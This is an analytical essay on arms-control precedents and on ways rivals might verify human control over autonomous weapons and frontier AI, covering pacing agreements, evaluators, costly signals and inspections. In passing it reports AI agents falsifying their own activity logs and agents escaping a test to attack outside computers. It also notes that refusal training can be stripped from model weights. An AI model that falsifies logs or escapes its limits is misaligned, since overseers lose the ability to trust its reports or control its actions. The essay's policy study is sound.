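The ban on blinding lasers resembles what campaigners want for autonomous weapons. States agreed on it under the same convention and consensus rule, before the weapon had spread. The protocol of October 1995 prohibits lasers specifically designed to cause permanent blindness. The Pentagon cancelled a rifle-mounted laser that month, when it was close to production. A Chinese company had offered a portable blinding laser at arms fairs that year, and reportedly stopped making it around 2000. The United States, Russia and China all joined the protocol, and no army is known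 to have used such lasers widely since.

The protocol on blinding lasers has no inspectors, so an army could hide a stock of them, though doctors would probably recognise the injuries if it used them. Armies also gave up little military value. They kept lasers for measuring distance, guiding bombs, damaging sensors and dazzling people temporarily, and a soldier who can aim a laser at an enemy's eyes can usually shoot him instead. Autonomy is harder to replace in a drone that has to reach its target through jamming.

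### A rival that cheated for two decades

President Richard Nixon renounced biological weapons in November 1969 without asking the Soviet Union for anything in return. The United States destroyed its stocks and limited itself to defensive research. In 1972 both countries signed a convention that banned the weapons worldwide but did not provide for inspections. The Soviet Union then built up a secret programme with tens of thousands of staff.

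In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military facility in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. American officials suspected the truth and accused Moscow of a violation but had no conclusive proof. The scale of the programme became clear only after a senior scientist defected in 1989, and President Boris Yeltsin acknowledged it in 1992.

The United States neither restarted its biological weapons programme nor lost influence, even after it came to suspect that the Soviet Union was cheating. The third premise implies that one or the other should have happened. Nixon's advisers had concluded that biological weapons were slow and unreliable, and that nuclear weapons already deterred a biological attack. They also worried that American research would show poorer countries how to make a cheap weapon of mass destruction. The United States could therefore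 manage without biological weapons whatever the Soviet Union did.

American restraint did not persuade the Soviet Union to reciprocate. Nixon had dismantled a real biological weapons programme, but Ken Alibek, a deputy head of the Soviet programme who later moved to the United States, recalled that he and his colleagues had assumed the Americans were still working in secret. That assumption may also have been convenient, because it justified their own work.

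### Landmines and the return of a threat

The landmine convention shows that states can agree to ban a weapon without the strongest military powers, but such a ban does not bind those powers. Supporters of a complete ban on anti-personnel mines grew tired of the consensus rule in the Geneva talks and negotiated a treaty outside them, finishing in 1997, less than a year after Canada had proposed it. More than 160 states eventually joined and destroyed over 55 million stockpiled mines. Russia, China and the United States never joined, although the United States restricted its own use of mines for several years.

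This record counts against Singapore's objection, because the treaty removed a great many mines even though the main powers did not join. The treaty's members also honoured their promise for years while Russia kept its mines, the opposite of what the third premise predicts.

Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022 and laid mines on a vast scale. Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Poland and Finland announced in 2025 that they would leave the Ottawa Convention, which bans anti-personnel mines, and all five withdrawals had taken effect by February 2026. The defence ministers of Poland and the Baltic states said that the military threat to countries bordering Russia and Belarus had grown considerably. Their governments had known for decades that Russia had mines, but they now thought they were more likely to need their own.

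Norway also borders Russia and stayed in the Ottawa Convention, so the threat did not force every neighbour to withdraw. But Norway's land border with Russia is about 200 kilometres long, while Finland's is more than 1,300, and mines are more useful to a country with a long border to defend and a small army.

The treaty's drafters foresaw that a state might want to leave during a war. Withdrawal takes six months, and a state that is fighting at the end of that period has to wait until the conflict is over. Ukraine, already at war, announced in 2025 that it was suspending the treaty instead, although the treaty has no provision for suspension. A rule against leaving in wartime is hard to enforce on a country that believes its survival is at stake.

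About 160 members remain in the treaty, so most of the restraint has lasted. But many of them face no enemy likely to invade, so their decision to stay is weaker evidence than the same decision by a country in Finland's position would have been.

### Human control over nuclear weapons

Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Lima on 16 November 2024 and affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Their statement is the only one of the four precedents that directly concerns human control over a decision. It is a political statement with no inspections or penalty.

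Each leader had strong reasons to agree even if the other promised nothing. A machine that could launch nuclear weapons by itself might start a war by mistake, and a leader who installed one would give up the most important power of the office. Even the Soviet Perimeter system, designed to retaliate if an attack killed the country's leaders, reportedly left the final step to officers in a bunker. The two governments may therefore have given up something neither wanted.

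The statement also covers very little. A president could make the final decision on the basis of an AI system's warning, with only a few minutes to question it, and human control might then be nominal. The Lima statement does not expressly protect the earlier step, at which Petrov judged a warning to be false. Either country would find it very hard to check how warning software influences the other's leaders.

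A wider demand met more resistance in December 2025, when the General Assembly called for human control and oversight of nuclear command, control and communications systems, including those that use AI. The vote was 118 to 9, with 44 abstentions, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee* (2025). The United States, Russia, Britain and France voted against, but China did not. The American vote is consistent with the Lima statement, which concerns only the decision to use the weapons. Britain, France and the United States had jointly promised in 2022 to keep people in control of all actions critical to nuclear use, so they may have objected to the Assembly making the demand more than to the principle.

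As of late 2026, neither the United States nor China is known to have withdrawn the statement, but no law requires Donald Trump's administration to honour what Biden said. According to RBC-Ukraine, the United States told the Geneva conference that Trump and Xi had discussed the need for human control over autonomous weapons at that month's Asia-Pacific summit. This suggests that both governments still accept the general idea, but it does not confirm the nuclear commitment. The United States also refused to support a binding treaty at the same conference.

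Wider nuclear diplomacy offers the statement little support. The 2026 review conference of the Non-Proliferation Treaty ended in May without consensus, according to Jiji Press' *U.N. Panel Adopts Japan-Led Nuke Abolition Resolution* (2026). The statement has gone two years without a known breach, but that is a short record, and a breach would probably stay secret.

### What lasting restraint had in common

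How easily a breach can be detected does not explain which commitments lasted. Mines are easier to detect than secret laboratories, yet five states abandoned the landmine convention while the United States kept its promise on biological weapons. Detection did matter for the Soviet Union, which could sign the 1972 biological weapons convention and violate it for two decades partly because nobody could inspect its laboratories.

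States also sometimes gave up weapons without their rivals doing the same. The United States gave up biological weapons unilaterally, and Finland destroyed its landmines although Russia had not. In these cases, restraint seems to have depended most on how badly a state expected to need the weapon it had given up. The United States had nuclear weapons to deter a biological attack, and armies had better weapons than blinding lasers. Finland and its neighbours expected to need mines much more after Russia invaded Ukraine.

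If this is right, the third premise is true of states only under certain conditions. A state is likely to copy a less careful rival when it expects to fight that rival and has no good substitute for what it gave up. The naval treaties of the 1930s, which broke down once war came, fit this pattern.

The pattern also makes the successes less impressive. A state that gives up a nearly useless weapon loses little, so its restraint is weak evidence that it would give up a valuable one.

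Some proposed limits on autonomous weapons would probably last better than others. Armies that depend on missile defence could not keep to a rule that required a person to approve every shot. A ban on weapons that hunt people without supervision might be easier to keep, as long as armies can still use human-directed drones for the same job. Jamming makes those drones less effective, so even this narrower ban would be under most pressure in a war like the one in Ukraine.

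The timing may still favour an agreement. Activists say drones able to strike independently have appeared in a few conflicts, but WFTV's *Nations agree to extend talks on AI killer robots* (2026), an Associated Press report, says they have not yet spread widely. States banned blinding lasers at a similar stage. An autonomous drone would be harder to recognise, though, because a software update might allow an aircraft that had needed a pilot to attack without one.

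Four cases cannot establish a general rule. They are not a random sample, and the nuclear statement has not yet faced a serious test. The reasoning may also be circular, since it is easy to decide afterwards that a state gave up a weapon because it did not need it. This objection applies less to the biological case, because Nixon's advisers recorded their doubts about the weapons before he renounced them, than to the laser case, where the Pentagon had wanted its rifle-mounted laser enough to bring it close to production.

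Chemical weapons show how hard it is to separate the possible causes of restraint. Under a convention signed in 1993, the United States and Russia destroyed more than 65,000 tonnes of chemical agents between them while international inspectors watched. That could mean inspection makes states willing to give up weapons they value. But the two countries agreed to this just after the Cold War, when neither expected to fight the other, and their generals had long doubted that the weapons were much use.

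## Ways to bind rivals: shared law, conditional promises and verification

The argument's fourth premise is that no actor can make its rivals keep human control. Rivals can bind each other to some promises. For example, inspectors watched the United States and Russia destroy their chemical weapons. Inspectors can weigh nerve agent, but it is much harder to establish whether an officer who approved a strike could have changed the outcome, and a promise that nobody can check does little to restrain a rival.

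### Law that covers every competitor

A legislature can require every company in a market to keep human control, so that none saves money by dropping it. A company may still break the law if it expects to get away with it. In the worked game, where two companies compete for a contract worth 100, a company with F at 15 gains 25 by dropping control, whatever its rival does. An expected fine of more than 25 would stop it. If the regulator catches only one offender in five, the fine has to exceed 125, which is more than the contract is worth. If it catches four in five, the fine only has to exceed 31.25.

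Audits make it more likely that a regulator catches offenders. Illinois requires developers of the most advanced AI to undergo audits, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). But auditors need a standard to check against, and some laws let each company write its own. California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. A developer that promises two weeks of human review before each release breaks its framework if it stops after one week, but a rival that promised three days could also stop after one week and still comply. This gives companies a reason to promise little. The blogger thezvi notes in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Anthropic wrote a separate framework for SB 53 alongside its own Responsible Scaling Policy.

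The EU's AI Act sets common duties that reach beyond Europe. It covers anyone who supplies an AI system to the EU market, wherever they are based, and foreign companies if people in the EU use the system's output. A firm in Texas that ranks applicants for a job in Lyon therefore has the same duties as its French rival. Fines for breaking most of these duties can reach 3 per cent of worldwide turnover, so a foreign company that sells little in Europe can still face a large fine.

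A company can, however, stay out of the European market or release its products there later. The EU's AI Act also exempts research on a system before it reaches the market, and systems used only for military or national security purposes. It therefore does not bind armies, which have some of the strongest reasons to give up control. Its oversight duty for high-risk systems is not yet in force.

In November 2026 Amodei asked Congress for a law covering all the leading American developers. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* lists his proposals, including independent tests, a government power to block unsafe models, and a possible wait of 60 to 90 days before a developer may use a powerful new model to build its successor. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel* quotes his September argument that regulation works best because it "covers even those who are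 unwilling to cooperate voluntarily". Some critics, such as Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders, want to go further and have a bill to ban superintelligent AI permanently.

President Trump opposes binding rules and can veto them. In *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, the podcast host Wiblin counts 56 Democrats in the new Senate and at least 250 in the House. Overriding a veto takes 67 senators and 290 representatives, so the Democrats would need 11 Republican senators and up to 40 Republican representatives, even if none of their own members dissented. Wiblin expects narrower measures to do better, such as requiring developers to protect their models from theft.

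A law that treats every company equally can still favour the largest. An audit costing 5 million dollars would be about 0.01 per cent of Anthropic's annualised revenue in May, but a quarter of the revenue of a young company that earns 20 million. The American Conservative predicts that Amodei's proposals will create a cartel for this reason. A legislature could exempt small developers, but then a small developer with a dangerous model would also escape the rules. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) relays another objection, by Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the AI video company Argil. He complains that Amodei writes at length about making AI trustworthy but not at all about the officials who would have the power to stop it.

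### Conditional promises among developers

Where no law applies, a company can make a conditional commitment, which binds it only while its rivals show the same restraint. How well this deters cheating depends on how quickly the rivals notice. Suppose the two companies in the worked game compete for work throughout the year. A company that drops control earns 65 a year until its rival notices and follows, and 35 a year after that, compared with 40 a year if both keep control. Over a year, cheating pays only if it goes unnoticed for more than two months. OpenAI took about that long to understand what its own agents were doing, and a competitor would probably take longer.

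The condition can also be so hard to meet that a developer risks nothing by making the promise. In June 2026 Anthropic said it would support a pause in AI development, but only if well-funded leading developers in several countries stopped "under the same conditions", Fortune (2026) reported. The mathematician Noah Giansiracusa told Scientific American (*Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced*) that he did not think this was a genuine call to slow down. An insincere company could have made the same offer, because the condition was unlikely to be met.

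In July, 1,224 employees of leading AI companies signed a letter called "Pacing the Frontier". They wrote that every company and country is under "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" the automation of AI research (quoted in thezvi, *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*). They asked the US government to support an international effort to build the technical and governance tools for controlling the pace. They did not ask anyone to slow down yet, and Fortune (2026) called their language careful and slightly vague. But building the tools first makes sense, because developers cannot rely on each other's promises until they can check them.

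In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Amodei proposed three steps. Each developer would give outside evaluators the kind of access an employee has. Developers in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and democratic governments would try to reach an understanding with authoritarian ones. Amodei committed Anthropic to the first step without waiting for anyone else, and called the evaluators the key to verifying any promise about pace.

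Sam Altman promised that OpenAI, like Anthropic, would admit outside evaluators. Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports that Elon Musk wrote "Dario is right", then added that research was unlikely to slow but that companies could withhold new capabilities from the public. Withholding a model protects the public from its misuse, but the developer can still use it internally to build the next one. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind supported the direction of Amodei's plan but thought the details needed work. None of the three promised a particular limit on the speed of development.

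The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed on 29 September, did not add a speed limit either. The companies agreed to internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press' *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). The accord is voluntary and nobody can enforce it in court. The government can punish a supplier without going to court, as Anthropic had found, but an administration that opposes binding rules may not want to punish companies for breaking voluntary ones.

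Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, doubts that the industry should police itself. He agrees with Amodei that commercial pressure makes the risks worse, but points out that Anthropic is currently winning the race it wants to slow. A leader gains more than its rivals from an agreement that freezes everyone's position, so rivals have reason to examine the terms closely even if Amodei is right about the risks.

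### Why agreeing to slow down may be illegal

Companies that agree to slow down together may break competition law. The Sherman Act, the main American law against cartels, prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. *AI Pacing Agreements*, an analysis by the law firm Holland & Knight, warns that a court could treat a pacing agreement as a restriction on output, like an agreement among oil companies to pump less. If judges decided that restricting output was its only purpose, they would find it illegal automatically, and a safety argument would probably not save it. If the restriction were part of a legitimate collaboration, they would weigh its benefits against its harm to competition.

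One case the firm cites is a 1978 Supreme Court ruling against a society of engineers that had forbidden its members to compete on price when bidding for work. The society argued that price competition would tempt engineers to cut corners and endanger the public. The Court refused to accept a defence based on the claim that competition itself is harmful. Developers who agreed to slow down because racing makes them careless would be making a similar argument.

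Holland & Knight see more legal room for developers to fund safety research together while each decides its own timetable. Existing exemptions for joint research give only partial protection. Developers can admit evaluators without any agreement with competitors, which may help explain why they have moved fastest on that. Congress could also exempt pacing agreements, or it could impose the limit itself, in which case the companies would simply be obeying the law. An exemption would need to be narrow, because executives who meet to discuss safety tests could also discuss prices.

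### What developers have done since October

On 15 October Anthropic announced that it had begun giving employee-like access to a team from METR, a non-profit that evaluates advanced models. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that six METR employees have company hardware, office space and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. They cannot see customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture. Anthropic cannot veto their findings but can require narrow redactions. METR may publicly question the redactions without revealing the redacted material.

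The same week, Reuters had reported that Anthropic and OpenAI wanted significant control over what reviewers could publish. thezvi concludes that the developers are doing something useful but have not delivered the full access they promised, partly because they want to protect their intellectual property. Full access and protection of intellectual property are hard to reconcile, because the methods that make a model dangerous may also be the ones competitors most want to copy.

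The evaluators' independence is also in dispute, since the developers choose them. The American Conservative notes that METR has received money from Open Philanthropy, a funder whose co-founder now works at Anthropic, though METR says it takes no money from AI companies. The magazine also claims that Anthropic is paying another evaluator, Accenture, $1 billion over five years. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) instead says that each company expects to invest at least that much in building up this kind of work. It acknowledges that nobody has yet settled how to fund independent evaluation.

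Rosenbacke and colleagues want a supervisor instead of an evaluator. A bank supervisor's pay does not depend on the bank's goodwill, and the supervisor can escalate from a question to a warning to an order, or freeze a product. They propose that developers pay into a common fund and give the supervisor a contractual power to stop large training runs and risky releases. An evaluator without these powers can still support a conditional commitment, because rivals mainly need to know that someone has broken a promise, but a supervisor could also prevent the harm.

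A separate METR study shows what outsiders can learn. On 5 November METR reported that Anthropic was developing AI about twice as fast as a year earlier, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). This was awkward for Anthropic, whose chief executive was asking the industry to slow down. METR had seen scores for unreleased models and interviewed staff, but Anthropic redacted a lot, including what was driving the acceleration. Its co-founder Sam McCandlish acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check but argued that publishing the details would help others go faster.

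Anthropic's limits on its own work suggest how much its rivals matter to it. Amodei wants Congress to impose a wait of 60 to 90 days on everyone, four to six times as long as Anthropic's own 14-day wait, which also exempts safety work. Either he will accept much more restraint when his competitors share it, or he finds it easier to recommend restraint than to practise it. Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, according to Freedom Bunker. It broke no promise, since the accord it had signed set no limit on pace.

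### Promises backed by a cost

States rarely let foreign evaluators into their laboratories, but they can make their promises more believable by attaching a cost to them. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) examines how the United States could convince its adversaries that it would not use very powerful AI to threaten their survival. The paper is not about human control, but its analysis of costs also applies to promises about control.

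They distinguish four kinds of cost. "Tying hands" means arranging to suffer a loss if one breaks a promise, for example by making the promise in public. Sunk costs are incurred at once and cannot be recovered, as when a country mobilises troops. Instalment costs are also unavoidable but fall due later, like the upkeep of a base abroad. Reducible costs are incurred at the start but can be recovered by keeping one's word, as with money held in escrow.

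The worked game shows why the differences matter. Suppose F is 15, the rival keeps control, and a company attaches a cost of 30 to its promise:

| | Company keeps control | Company drops control |
|---|---|---|
| **No signal** | 40 | 65 |
| **Tying hands: loses 30 if it breaks its promise** | 40 | 35 |
| **Sunk cost: spends 30 now** | 10 | 35 |
| **Instalment cost: owes 30 later in any case** | 10 | 35 |
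| **Reducible cost: deposits 30, returned if it keeps control** | 40 | 35 |

Only tying hands and the deposit make keeping control the better choice. Spending 30 outright could still be evidence of honesty if honest companies were more willing to do it. But a rival's restraint is worth 30 to either kind of company, since an honest one gets 40 instead of 10 and a cheat gets 65 instead of 35. A cheat will therefore spend just as much to look trustworthy. Patell and Guest think an aggressive state would gain even more than a restrained one from calming its adversaries.

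They also describe two problems that affect every kind of signal. A penalty that looks large today might be trivial to a state that AI has made far more powerful, and a state's intentions can change along with its leaders. The first problem probably matters less for promises about human control, because breaking them rarely brings world dominance. But a change of leaders weakens these promises as much as any other signal, and Biden's statement with Xi on nuclear weapons has this problem now that Trump is president.

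A state could go further and make the forbidden act impossible. Patell and Guest consider AI systems that would refuse to help attack another country's sovereignty, but nobody yet knows how to make such refusals reliable. An army could more easily build a missile launcher that will not fire until someone turns a physical key. The key would delay firing in an emergency, and the army's engineers could presumably bypass it, given time. Patell and Guest doubt that any single measure would reassure a frightened adversary, though several together might be enough if the adversary was initially unsure of American intentions.

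A deposit or a public promise also requires someone to check whether the promiser has kept its word. Otherwise a state could drop human control and still get its deposit back.

### What an inspector could see

Inspectors visiting an air defence battery could count the operators and check that their consoles and radio links work. During an exercise, they could feed in false targets and see whether the crew rejects them. They could learn more from some weapons, such as a drone with no antenna for its operator. But an antenna would show only that someone could steer the drone in flight, not that anyone would.

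Software is the main difficulty. The requirement that a person approve each shot may be a single setting, which an army could switch on for an inspection and off afterwards without changing anything an inspector can see. Patell and Guest describe the same problem with AI models. Anyone who has a model's weights can easily undo the training that makes it refuse certain requests, so inspectors need to know that nobody has altered the model since they tested it.

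They also need to know that no other systems are hidden. For the most advanced models, Patell and Guest suggest that this might mean tracking large amounts of computing power across a whole country, because training such models takes huge data centres. That would not help with a drone's targeting software, which can run on a small computer.

Inspectors could record a digital fingerprint of a weapon's software, a short code that changes if anyone alters the program, and compare it with a new one on their next visit. This would reveal a permanent change, but an army could wait and load different software on the first day of a war. A software update might take minutes, whereas restarting a missile factory takes months and gives an enemy some warning.

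Logs could cover the time between visits. A useful log would record when the system proposed a target, what the officer looked at, how long the decision took and whether the officer ever refused. Inspectors would need to read only a random sample of the records. If officers had skipped the proper review in 5 per cent of strikes, a random sample of 60 strikes would have about a 95 per cent chance of including at least one that wasn't properly reviewed.

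This works only if the log is accurate. OpenAI's agents falsified their own activity logs in July, and Rosenbacke and colleagues conclude that a separate monitoring system, never the agent itself, should write the log. An army has more ways to deceive an inspector than an agent does, so the recorder would have to be sealed, like the one in an airliner. Logs also contain military secrets, such as how an army finds its targets. States might agree to show them only after a delay, or only to inspectors from a neutral country, but a delay would give a cheating state more time to use its advantage.

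### The missile inspections of 1987

Anthropic has pointed to agreements on intermediate-range nuclear missiles as a loose model for a coordinated slowdown in AI, according to Scientific American. In the best known, a 1987 treaty, the United States and the Soviet Union gave up all ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. They destroyed 2,692 missiles by 1991 and let each other's inspectors verify compliance.

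American inspectors stayed at the gates of a Soviet missile factory in Votkinsk for 13 years. The factory still made a permitted missile whose first stage looked much like that of a banned one, so the inspectors could measure what left the plant and X-ray the containers. Soviet inspectors watched a plant in Utah in the same way. Two states with thousands of warheads aimed at each other therefore verified a promise about valuable weapons, which counts heavily against the fourth premise.

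But the missiles were large, came from known factories and took a long time to replace. The treaty also banned the whole class, so finding a single missile proved a breach. A rule on human control would usually let armies keep the weapon and restrict how they use it. Drones with and without human control can look identical, even under X-ray. A hardware rule, such as requiring every armed drone to carry a receiver for a recall signal, would be closer to the 1987 treaty. Inspectors could check that the receiver was there and worked, but not that anyone would send the signal.

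The treaty did not last either. Its factory inspections ended in 2001, as scheduled. In 2014 the United States accused Russia of testing a banned missile, which Russia denied, and in 2019 the United States withdrew from the treaty.

### Getting ahead first

Some people would deal with careless rivals by getting far enough ahead of them to have time to be careful. Amodei considers a pause infeasible and undesirable, partly because "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first". He backs restrictions on selling advanced chips to China and better protection against the theft of models. There are strong reasons for seeking a lead. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, a leader with a rival close behind has little room for precautions. A government that stops while a hostile one continues may also have to live with whatever its rival builds.

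The strategy assumes that the leader can tell how far ahead it is, will use its lead to work on control, and will not frighten its rivals into going faster. It also assumes that the lead is long enough. Amodei estimates that American developers are rarely more than six to 12 months ahead of Chinese models, according to Freedom Bunker. Suppose they lead by nine months and must wait after each new generation of models. If each wait sets them back 60 days, four generations use up eight of the nine months. At 90 days each, the lead is gone after three. The lead would probably shrink more slowly than this, because people can keep working without the newest model, and chip restrictions may slow China too.

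But in September Amodei hoped that slowing down would buy "an extra year or two" for safety research, which is longer than the lead he describes. To gain that much time without falling behind, the United States would need China to slow down too, or would first have to widen its lead by racing harder. Wiblin also thinks it entirely possible that the Chinese government is stealing the weights of American models, which would make the lead less secure because American progress would speed up China as well.

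A leader also might not slow down once it could. METR found that Anthropic was accelerating when many people regarded it as the front runner. Anthropic's later decision to delay training by six weeks is slight evidence that a leader would slow down. But a leader can always find a reason to extend its lead a little further before it starts being careful, especially if it can't be sure how close its rivals are.

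The main objection is that rivals can reason in the same way. Alberto recounts in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that Trump said "whoever wins AI wins" when he rejected a slowdown. A Chinese official who believed this would conclude that China has to hurry. The Chinese side dismissed Amodei's proposal as a "Cold War playbook", and the state-run Global Times called it an attempt to preserve American dominance of the technology. Patell and Guest warn that fear of a decisive American lead could push other governments into reckless development or, in the extreme case, a preventive attack. The United States could promise to be careful and considerate after winning, but by then its rivals would have no way to enforce the promise.

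### Talks between Washington and Beijing

The United States and China have nevertheless begun to talk. After Trump and Xi met in September, the United States announced a channel for reporting AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", with another exchange due by November, according to Axios' *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). China calls the dialogue the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue".

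The incident channel requires little trust. If a swarm of American agents escaped from a test and attacked Chinese computers, as OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, the United States would want to tell China quickly that it was an accident. China would want to know, though it might not believe the explanation. Both countries gain from avoiding a war over a mistake, so neither has much reason to abandon the channel. However, the channel does not oblige either country to keep people in control of algorithmic decisions.

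Regular talks could also help with the problem of changing leaders. Patell and Guest regard private assurances as weak evidence because a government gives up nothing by making them, but they think repeated contact lets each side notice if the other's aims are shifting. Officials can also use the talks to negotiate promises that require each side to give something up. The two governments might begin, for example, by letting each other's officers watch an exercise in which a crew has to reject false targets, which would give away few secrets. The observers would learn how well that crew could use its control on that day, but not which software the army would load in a war.
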